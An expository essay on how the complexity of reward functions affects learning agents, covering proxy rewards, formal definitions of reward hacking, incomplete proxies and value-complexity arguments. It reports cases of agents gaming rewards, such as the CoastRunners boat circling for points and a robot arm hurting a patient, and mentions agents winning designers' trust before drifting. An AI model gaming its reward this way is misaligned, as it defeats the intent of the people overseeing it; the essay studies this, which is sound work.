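# Simple and Rich Reward Functions: How Complexity Affects the Performance and Robustness of Learning Agents

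## Rewards, values and the meaning of complexity and robustness

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. A designer either writes the rule by hand or uses human judgments to train another program to compute the reward. A reward function can be one line long, such as 1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it. It can also add up a dozen measurements of a robot's movement, or be a neural network with billions of parameters that grades a chatbot's answers.

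There is no general rule for how much to put into a reward function. A simple reward function is easy to check, but it may leave out things people care about, and an agent may learn slowly from it. A rich one can fix both problems, but it has more parts to get wrong.

### A corridor with a goal at the end

A corridor has four cells: A, B, C and a goal. An agent starts in A, three steps from the goal. The state is the cell the agent is in. On each step it takes one of two actions, moving forward or staying where it is. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, which may involve chance. The reward function gives a reward of 1 for the step that enters the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step.

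An agent that starts at A and always moves forward receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1. It tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor gamma for each step of delay. With gamma at 0.9, the return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The return is 0.9 from B and 1 from C.

Those three numbers form the value function of the always-forward policy. Sutton and Barto (2018) define the value of a state under a policy as the expected return from starting in that state and following that policy, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. The value of A equals the reward for leaving A plus gamma times the value of B, or 0 + 0.9 × 0.9. This relation, called the Bellman equation, carries the reward at the far end of the corridor back to earlier states, so it can guide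 the first step.

Changing the policy changes the value function even though the reward stays the same. If the agent stays put half the time, the values of A, B and C drop to about 0.61, 0.74 and 0.91.

### Reward, value function and human values

The designer set the reward for the step into B at 0, but the trained agent estimates the value of being there at 0.9. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes immediate rewards, which come from the environment, from long-run values, which the agent has to keep estimating from experience.

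Experienced people confuse rewards with values. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent should spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Most participants (83%) chose the numbers by asking how good each condition was. One of them assigned −1 to hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to fed but thirsty, and 1 to neither. These numbers rank the conditions sensibly, but the agent collects them at every step, and its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Overall, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy departed from the task in at least some layouts of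 the grid.

A third concept is human values, meaning what the people the agent serves care about. The true reward would express exactly what the designer wants, but usually nobody has it, so the agent is trained on a proxy reward. Even the score by which a designer judges the finished agent is a stand-in. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for having language models write reward functions, therefore distinguishes between the intended behaviour, the training reward and the benchmark score. In one of its simulations, a robot arm learned to scratch a patient's itch and earned at least 75% of the environment's built-in reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The same policy did poorly on a second reward, which the environment's makers had built to represent patients' preferences.

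### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

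DeepMind (2020) interprets the case as an example of shaping, which adds rewards meant to speed up learning. On this interpretation, the rewards for targets changed which policy was best.

To say that reward hacking lowers the true reward, we need a point of comparison. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, bases its formal definition on whether true return can ever fall when proxy return rises. A later definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, compares the agent with a reference policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits, and hacking occurs when an agent that optimizes the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy did. The correlation may not hold in situations the reference policy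 never reaches. For example, an ordinary racer hits targets while moving round the course, so score and progress rise together, but they may not do so in the lagoon.

### What makes a reward complex

Researchers call a reward simple or complex in at least five senses, and the senses can disagree.

The number of terms is the easiest measure of a reward function's complexity to apply. Many hand-written rewards are weighted sums of features, such as how close a gripper is to a cube and how high the cube is. Description length is the length of the shortest text or program that computes the reward. Density is how often the agent gets feedback. A sparse reward gives feedback only at rare events such as success, while a dense one gives it at most steps or for partial success. For a learned reward, one can also count the model's parameters.

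The remaining measure is information about the true reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. For example, if the goal is equally likely to be in any of eight cells, a proxy that rewards only the correct cell carries three bits. They prove that if the designer's only input is a k-bit message, the resulting proxy carries at most k bits about the true reward. A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons therefore cannot contain more information about the designer's wishes than the comparisons do, though it may extract more of that information.

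Instead of giving 1 at the goal, the corridor could give −1 for every step until the agent gets there, as Sutton and Barto suggest for a robot in a maze. The return from A would then be −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. For any policy, the new return is nine times the old one minus ten, so both rewards rank all policies identically. They are equally short and equally informative, yet one is as sparse as a reward can be and the other is nonzero at every step. The rankings match only because of discounting. Without discounting, an agent that receives 1 for arriving gets the same return however long it takes, while the step penalty still favours speed.

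Conversely, a reward model with many parameters can behave like a very simple rule. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer averaging about 184 words and a correct one averaging about 171. A second test padded the correct answer to about 477 words. An older model with hundreds of millions of parameters did no better than chance in the first test but usually picked the correct answer in the second, so on these problems it was working as little more than a word count. Several newer models, with up to 8 billion parameters, instead scored long answers so much lower that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

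| Reward | Terms | Description | Information about the true reward | Feedback | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering the goal | one | one line | 3 bits | one step per episode | none |
| −1 for each step until the goal | one | one line | 3 bits | every step | none |
| Large network with random weights | none that anyone could list | as long as the list of weights | 0 bits | every step | billions |
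| Large network that has learned only "longer is better" | one in effect | short rule, long program | little | once per answer | hundreds of millions |

The network with random weights, an extreme case that Marklund and colleagues also use, is enormous but contains no information about what anyone wants.

### What a reward can be robust to

Robustness is how well an agent's behaviour does, as measured by the true reward, when something differs from what was planned. This may be the reward itself, the strength of the optimization, the environment or the learning algorithm.

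Specification error is any difference between proxy and true reward that changes which behaviour is preferred. Setting the reward at the end of the corridor to 0.8 instead of 1 is not a specification error, because every policy keeps its rank. But suppose a bug gives a reward of 0.1 for each step on which the agent stays still. Waiting in A forever now has a return of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 and so on, which adds up to 1, while walking to the goal still has a return of only 0.81. The agent therefore never goes to the goal, even though the reward for each step of waiting is only a tenth of the reward for reaching it. Its regret is the true return it forgoes, 0.81.

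Harder optimization can expose an existing error in a reward function. A less capable agent that never found the lagoon would have raced badly but done nothing worse. Marklund and colleagues' central argument is that, under the conditions they set out, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from an agent competent enough to reach outcomes where the proxy and true rewards diverge. Good results with a weak agent are therefore only weak evidence that a reward function is sound.

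Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write a reward with particular training situations in mind, and that the same reward can lead to undesired behaviour elsewhere, such as on a new type of terrain. Booth and colleagues measured a similar effect in their grid world, where 83% of participants wrote rewards that were valid when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 47% wrote rewards that were still valid when the two lay in opposite corners.

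Wrong outputs from a reward function do not always lead to wrong behaviour. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to reproduce the reward of a grid in which the agent must reach and cover a goal block. The network matched the true reward closely, but it did so by giving 1 whenever no goal block was visible. In a second grid, with two goal blocks, its outputs were badly wrong because one block always remained in view. Agents that learned from it still did almost as well as agents that learned from the true reward. The paper also describes an environment in which the network would cause wrong behaviour. It contains an object that deletes all the goal blocks, and the network would reward the agent for going straight to that object.

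A change in the learning algorithm is the departure that designers are least likely to think of. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 versions of their four-number reward and trained agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the actual task, then repeated this with other settings. The rank correlation between a gamma of 0.99 and a gamma of 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing gamma also changes the return that the agent is maximizing. Changing the learning rate is a cleaner test because it only affects how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and the correlation there was 0.11. Across four algorithms, using 107 rewards that participants had written, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These results come from one toy task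 and may well differ elsewhere, but they suggest that whether a reward is good often depends on the learner.

### The designer's problem

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two extremes of the trade-off. A reward may be easy to optimize but poorly aligned with what the designer wants, or well aligned but too sparse to learn from, such as one a robot receives only when it completes the job. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise finds that efficient learning and faithful behaviour often conflict.

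Richer rewards help with both. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and so knocks over a vase in its path. A penalty for breaking the vase would fix this, but they add that a real room contains many other things the robot could damage, and that listing them all may not be feasible.

Each term added to a reward function brings a weight that somebody has to set. Terms also interact, and the number of pairs rises from three with three terms to 45 with ten. In practice, people tune rewards by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that in all eight publications for which the design process was described, researchers had defined a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or features until the agent drove acceptably. Roy notes that the effect of a new term is hard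 to foresee because rewards accumulate over time, discounting distorts them and the terms compete. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from the learned reward used to train a language model. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell. Neither of these side effects appeared when they trained without the penalty.

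Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. Few designers follow this advice. In Booth and colleagues' study, 97% of participants added guidance to the reward, although every algorithm on offer could have learned without it. A short reward function can still be exploited. The boat agent exploited a reward with a single rule, which gave points for targets.

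The decisions come in a rough order. The designer starts with the goal and asks whether a simpler reward can stand in for all of it, and how much about human values the reward has to contain. Next, the designer chooses the terms meant only to help the agent learn, and the rule that combines several terms, or a list of written criteria, into one number. If the reward is itself a trained model, someone must choose how flexible that model should be. The designer then compares the candidate rewards and trains an agent on one of them, knowing that the reward still contains errors.

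## When a simpler reward can stand in for the full goal

A designer can safely leave something out of a proxy reward if an agent that improves by the proxy can never get worse by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues base their definition of hacking on this idea. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in the set in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Otherwise, they are unhackable, even if one gives equal returns to two policies that the other separates.

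### A robot with three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward function is a list of three numbers, one for each room in that order, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms the robot cleans. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Policies ranked in opposite orders | Result |
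|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | none | unhackable |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | attic alone; bedroom and kitchen | hackable |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | none | unhackable |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | attic and bedroom; kitchen alone | hackable |

In the top row, the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If one choice of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy, it does so by at least 1. The kitchen is worth only 1, so counting it could make the two choices equal but could not reverse their order. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, the order can be reversed. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 under the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2.

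The lower half of the table shows a proxy that includes every room but gives them all the same value. With true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and any single room at most 2, so a robot that counts rooms never gets the order wrong. If the kitchen is worth 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but a robot that counts rooms still ranks those two above it.

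Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that a proxy can omit things if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. This is slightly too permissive. Suppose the true reward is 3 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 1.5 for the kitchen, and the proxy keeps the first two values but gives the kitchen 0. The kitchen matters less than either of the other rooms, yet the proxy ranks the attic (3) above the bedroom and kitchen together (2), while the true reward ranks it below them (3 against 3.5). For a proxy that keeps the true values of some rooms and drops the rest, the omitted total must be no larger than the smallest gap between any two different returns the proxy can produce. Here the omitted 1.5 is larger than the gap of 1 between the attic and the bedroom.

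The paper also defines a stricter relation, simplification. A simplification of the true reward ties at least one pair of policies that the true reward ranks differently, and it never reverses a ranking or breaks a tie. For example, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of the true reward [1, 1.5, 2]. If the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0], the pair is unhackable, but the proxy is not a simplification because it ranks the attic above the kitchen when the owner is indifferent between them.

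### Why randomness removes the safe cases

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it alone. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 has an expected return of 0.5, and cleaning the kitchen with certainty has a return of 0. Under the true reward [1, 1, 1], the expected returns are 0.5 and 1. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy, which was safe when the robot couldn't randomize, is now hackable.

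Making the kitchen less valuable would not help. If it were worth only 0.01, cleaning the attic with probability 0.005 would still score higher than cleaning the kitchen under the proxy and lower under the true reward. Because the robot can act randomly, the gap between two policies' proxy returns can be arbitrarily small, so omitting even a tiny reward can make the proxy rank two policies in the wrong order.

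The general result has a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point in a cube, whose three coordinates are the probabilities of cleaning each room. For any reward function, the policies with the same expected return lie on a plane, and the planes for different returns are parallel. If the proxy's planes are not parallel to the true reward's, they cross, and where they cross inside the cube, moving in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. For example, the policy at the center of the cube cleans each room with probability 0.5. Raising the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 increases the proxy return from 1 to 1.1 but reduces the true return from 1.5 to 1.4.

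In larger environments, visit counts replace the three probabilities. A visit count is the expected number of times a policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits discounted. Expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count, so the surfaces of equal return are still flat. The argument needs only some room to move in every direction from a policy. A policy set provides this room if it contains an open set, meaning a policy together with all the policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over any such policy set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

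The theorem holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions. It still applies when bad policies are ruled out, because the set of policies whose return is within some small margin of the best possible also contains an open set. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a different way, by comparing the directions in which small changes to a policy raise each return. It also extends the result to agents that plan with a mistaken model of how their environment works.

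A designer can therefore still simplify the form of a reward. In the corridor, a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 1 per step rank all policies identically when the agent discounts, so either can replace the other. But by the strict definition, a proxy cannot drop anything that affects the true ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude from this that if people's values as a whole are the true reward, then a reward for one narrow task is a proxy for them, and the pair will be hackable.

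### When the agent has a limited list of policies

Safe omissions become possible again if the agent can adopt only finitely many policies, such as the deterministic ones in a finite environment. The proof works by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. This eventually reverses every ranking, so some pair of policies must swap order along the way, and they must tie before they swap. The reward at the first such tie is an unhackable proxy because it ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently but has not yet reversed any ranking.

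*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem in one detail. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, every tie along the path happens at once, and the reward at that point is trivial. In the simplest case there are only two policies, and another reward can only rank them the same way, reverse them or tie them. Such cases are easy to exclude.

The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but that proxy may not drop the distinction the designer wanted to drop. Skalse and colleagues analyse an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies. In each of the 12, exactly one pair of policies can be given equal value without making all four equal, and which pair depends on the ranking. In larger environments, simplification gets harder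 when the true reward already ties many different kinds of behaviour, because a simplification has to preserve those ties.

It is unclear how useful the finite case is in practice. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same definition to language models, where a policy is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Training adjusts these probabilities in small steps, so a guarantee that covers only a short, fixed list of policies is of little use.

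### How strict the standard should be

Skalse and colleagues say that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of policies against the proxy even if no training run would produce either of them. It is also symmetric, so it treats undiscovered good behaviour as seriously as bad behaviour. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle do far more good by solving climate change, which its reward ignores, but designers need not worry that it will do this by accident and then be trained out of it. Skalse and colleagues do worry about simple behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, because an agent might learn it early, win its designers' trust, and then lose true return as training continues.

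A hackable proxy also does not necessarily get hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The standard is still this strict because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through.

Skalse and colleagues propose, for future work, relaxing the definition to ignore reversals that lower the true return by less than some tolerance. Small omissions would then be acceptable again. Suppose the terms left out can add anything from 0 to W to the return. A policy with a higher proxy return than another can then have a lower true return, but the difference is less than W. In the cleaning example, the loss is at most one dirty kitchen, whether or not the robot randomizes. W is a total over time, so a term that is small at each step can still matter. A term worth only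 0.01 per step adds up to 1 when gamma is 0.99, which is as much as the reward for reaching the goal of the corridor.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer another relaxed definition, under which a correlated proxy is hackable only if optimizing it yields less true return than the reference policy does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the example of average traffic speed as a proxy for commuting time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this test less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

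By this test, what the designer can leave out of the reward depends on how good the reference policy already is. Suppose the reference policy cleans each of the three rooms with probability 0.5, for a true return of 1.5. A robot that maximizes [1, 1, 0] cleans at least two rooms and passes, while one that maximizes [1, 0, 0] may clean only the attic, so it fails. If the reference policy instead cleans each room with probability 0.9, its true return is 2.7, and the proxy [1, 1, 0] fails too. Passing also depends on what the agent does in unfamiliar situations, so this definition is paired with methods that keep the agent close to the reference policy during training.

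### Leaving things out when resources are limited

These definitions all concern whether a proxy could mislead an agent. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) examines when a proxy must do so. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility, which serves as the true reward, rises with each of them. The proxy includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each one it includes. Every attribute has a lower bound, and a resource constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. A robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can be.

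If this process converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and increase the proxy reward, so the process would not yet have converged.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose all the lower bounds are 0 and the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being.

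| State | Proxy (sum of the first two) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6 | 18 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to 90 at the start, so the system can improve revenue and engagement without reducing diversity or well-being until it uses up the slack, at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6). After that, it has to take resources from diversity and well-being. If it treats the members of each pair alike, true utility keeps rising until the system reaches the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5). The proxy can still increase beyond this point, so the system continues. The last step in the table is the worst trade, raising the proxy by less than 0.15 and lowering true utility by almost 1.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy in their version of the example,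 and in each case utility eventually fell below its starting level.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which true utility must eventually fall to any chosen level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy names and whatever path the robot takes. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. This holds, for instance, when utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, increasing any attribute always uses resources at or above some minimum rate, and further increases bring ever less utility for the resources they use. The second condition is that some attribute the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound.

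Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), objects that these conditions do not capture when proxies fail. Whether a proxy fails depends heavily on the lower bounds. Neth gives a two-attribute case in which optimizing the proxy leaves people better off than before. The same can happen with the recommender if it has a poor starting point. From (3, 3, 3, 3), optimizing the incomplete proxy raises utility from 12 to 14.1. Raising the lower bounds also helps. If something outside the reward, such as a hard limit in the software, kept diversity and well-being from falling below 4, the system would end at about (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), with a utility of 19.7.

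Neth's other objection is that the theorem's condition on feasible states excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Proxies fail for such functions too. Passing the sum of the four attributes through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 would give utility a lower bound without changing the ranking of states, so the recommender would still move past the best state.

These objections seem right to me as a matter of logic, but they leave the simpler result standing.

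Fully optimizing a fixed proxy drives every attribute the proxy omits to its minimum. This can lead to the best state only if those attributes are also at their minimum in that state.

### Naming everything but weighing it wrongly

A designer might respond by naming all four attributes and guessing how much each one matters. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies of this kind, which rise with every attribute that people care about but trade them off at different rates than people would. Optimizing such a proxy takes the agent to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. But the frontier can include very bad states, and Cross and colleagues prove that every point on it maximizes some proxy that rises with every attribute. In their example, a restaurant agent is rewarded for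 both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

In the recommender, the state (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier, so a proxy that includes all four attributes could still reduce utility to 10 in the worst case. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Ordinary mistakes in the weights do much less damage here. If the designer gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of the other two, the system ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19. With ten times the weight, utility falls to 15.5, and with diversity and well-being left out, it falls to 14.1. In this example, giving an attribute a rough weight is better than leaving it out, provided that the designer can measure it.

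### Holding the rest still, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for designers who cannot name every attribute. One is to let the reward refer to the whole state, so that the robot improves the named attributes while keeping all the others unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. The recommender would use up the slack and stop at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), with a utility of 19.5. But the robot has to hold steady a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to do this by penalizing changes to the world in general, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

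The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because the robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacts, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute the proxy leaves out only to free resources for one the proxy includes.

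The person should then name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources from a small increase. In the recommender, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current value. At (3, 3, 6, 6) it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy was right at first. It stops being right at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal. Each round raises true utility as long as the robot moves slowly enough for the person to notice such changes and does not interfere with the updates.

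Combining the two remedies is certain to reach the best state, though neither is certain to do so alone. In each round, the person names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. From (3, 3, 6, 6), naming revenue and diversity leads to (5.24, 3, 5.24, 6). Naming engagement and well-being next leads to (5.24, 4.74, 5.24, 4.74), and two more rounds reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Each proxy includes at most two attributes. However, the combination requires the person to judge in every round how much each attribute currently matters, and the robot to meet the demands of both remedies at once.

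A fixed proxy can also be useful if the agent does not optimize it too hard, as the early rows of the table suggest. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of bits of information about the true reward, some proxy improves on the current situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. They also prove that a sufficiently capable agent needs an enormous amount of this information to be safe.

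### Incomplete contracts

Employers have long faced the same problem with workers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract, which ideally would state what the worker receives for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers consider such a contract practically impossible because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot enforce terms about things that nobody can observe or describe clearly. Each of these obstacles has a counterpart in reward design. The parties also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer plans to update the proxy.

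Economists have also found that it can be better not to reward something that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from Holmström and Milgrom, who consider paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers would then spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. By the same reasoning, if designers can't reliably reward a self-driving car for cooperating with other drivers, they may need to weaken its reward for speed. The comparison is limited because a teacher on a fixed salary still has reasons to teach, while an agent with a constant reward has no reason to choose one action over another.

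They draw a different lesson from contracts that in effect sell the firm to the worker, who then bears all the consequences of the work. The equivalent in reward design is to add broad measures of outcomes. They suggest that the reward for a system that tags photographs on a social network might also include the size of the network, advertising revenue and bad publicity. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, a reward for accurate tags alone might have counted this as one more error, but the offence it caused probably hurt the company on all of these measures. Such measures are crude, but they can reflect harms that the designers didn't think to include.

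Contracts work despite their gaps because the written terms are only part of the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that earns reward for moving boxes and knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase. The contract does not mention vases, but the mover knows that breaking one could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Lawyers would call the duty to avoid breaking it an implied term. No fixed penalty for breakage could replace this term, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the vase hardly matters, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all such norms into an agent is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They conjecture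 that agents will instead need a way to infer unstated terms from the rules and customs around them, as the mover does.

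## How much a reward must say about human values

If an agent cannot infer unstated norms as the mover does, the designer has to put them into the reward, and nobody knows how many there are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that even a small task can depend on almost all of them.

### A rescue from a burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which makes any outcome its user specifies more likely, within the laws of physics. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device does not understand English, so the user gives it her distance from the center of the building as a score to raise. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user adds that the building must not explode, she falls from a second-story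 window and breaks her neck.

Each patch to the wish rules out one bad way of granting it and leaves the others open. The user wants the mother to be alive, but also unburned and not traumatized. The user would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though would rather avoid it, but would not accept the death of another person. Nobody can know in advance which of these judgments will matter, because that depends on how the device grants the wish. Yudkowsky sets aside devices that are not very powerful or intelligent, and concludes that for the rest "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A description of that morality would be finite, but long.

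Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* bases the argument on the orthogonality thesis and three claims about human values. The thesis holds that an agent can be extremely capable whatever its goal, so intelligence alone will not give it good goals.

Intrinsic complexity means that human values contain many independent facts. The article quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Freedom does not reduce to happiness, even though a little more freedom often makes people happier. A powerful agent that cared only about happiness would find more effective ways to produce it, such as creating a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness. Even one item on the list can contain many facts. An AI asked for worthwhile happiness might propose tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a brain with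 a wire in its pleasure center, then a person in a simulated world. Ruling out each proposal requires a fact that the earlier corrections did not imply.

Incompressibility means that no short rule generates all these facts. The article's main argument for it is that there are so few short programs that hardly any 1,000-byte string can be compressed even to 990 bytes. This is weak evidence about human values, because evolution and culture produced them and may have left patterns that a random string would lack. The article acknowledges that it has no general proof and cites failed reductions, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to explain all values as pleasure. It also notes that a short program might pick out human values by re-running evolution many times, but excludes this because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power.

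Fragility means that a small gap in the specification can destroy most of what people care about. An agent with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the possible good instead of 95%. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives three examples. A mind that lacks only boredom replays one ideal experience forever. A mind that values the feelings of discovery and love, but not their real objects, spends its time feeling that it has made discoveries. A mind that places no value on experience makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that all would be. *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

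### Whether a small error is fatal

Neth argues that an imperfect proxy can still leave people better off. Whether it does depends partly on how the parts of human values combine. In the recommender example the parts add up, so losing two of the four still left some value. Yudkowsky's examples work more like a product, in which a zero for any one part makes the total zero. The table compares the two cases for the same recommender, with the best possible result set at 100%.

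| Proxy | State after full optimization | Utility as a sum | Utility as a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four attributes, equal weights | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100% | 100% |
| first two weighted double | (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2) | 95% | 64% |
| first two weighted tenfold | (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) | 77% | 4% |
| first two only | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 71% | 0% |

Even when utility is a product of the attributes, mistakenly doubling two weights preserves most of it. Leaving attributes out destroys all of it, and a tenfold error in the weights is nearly as bad. Calling an error "small" is therefore too vague to settle the dispute, because a proxy missing only 5% of its text can lack something essential, while one that is slightly wrong everywhere can do little harm.

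### Whether narrow tasks need less

Most designers want a robot that does a limited task, such as moving boxes. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, recommended that developers start with goals of limited scope instead of trying to solve all of morality first. Matthew Barnett quotes the talk in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

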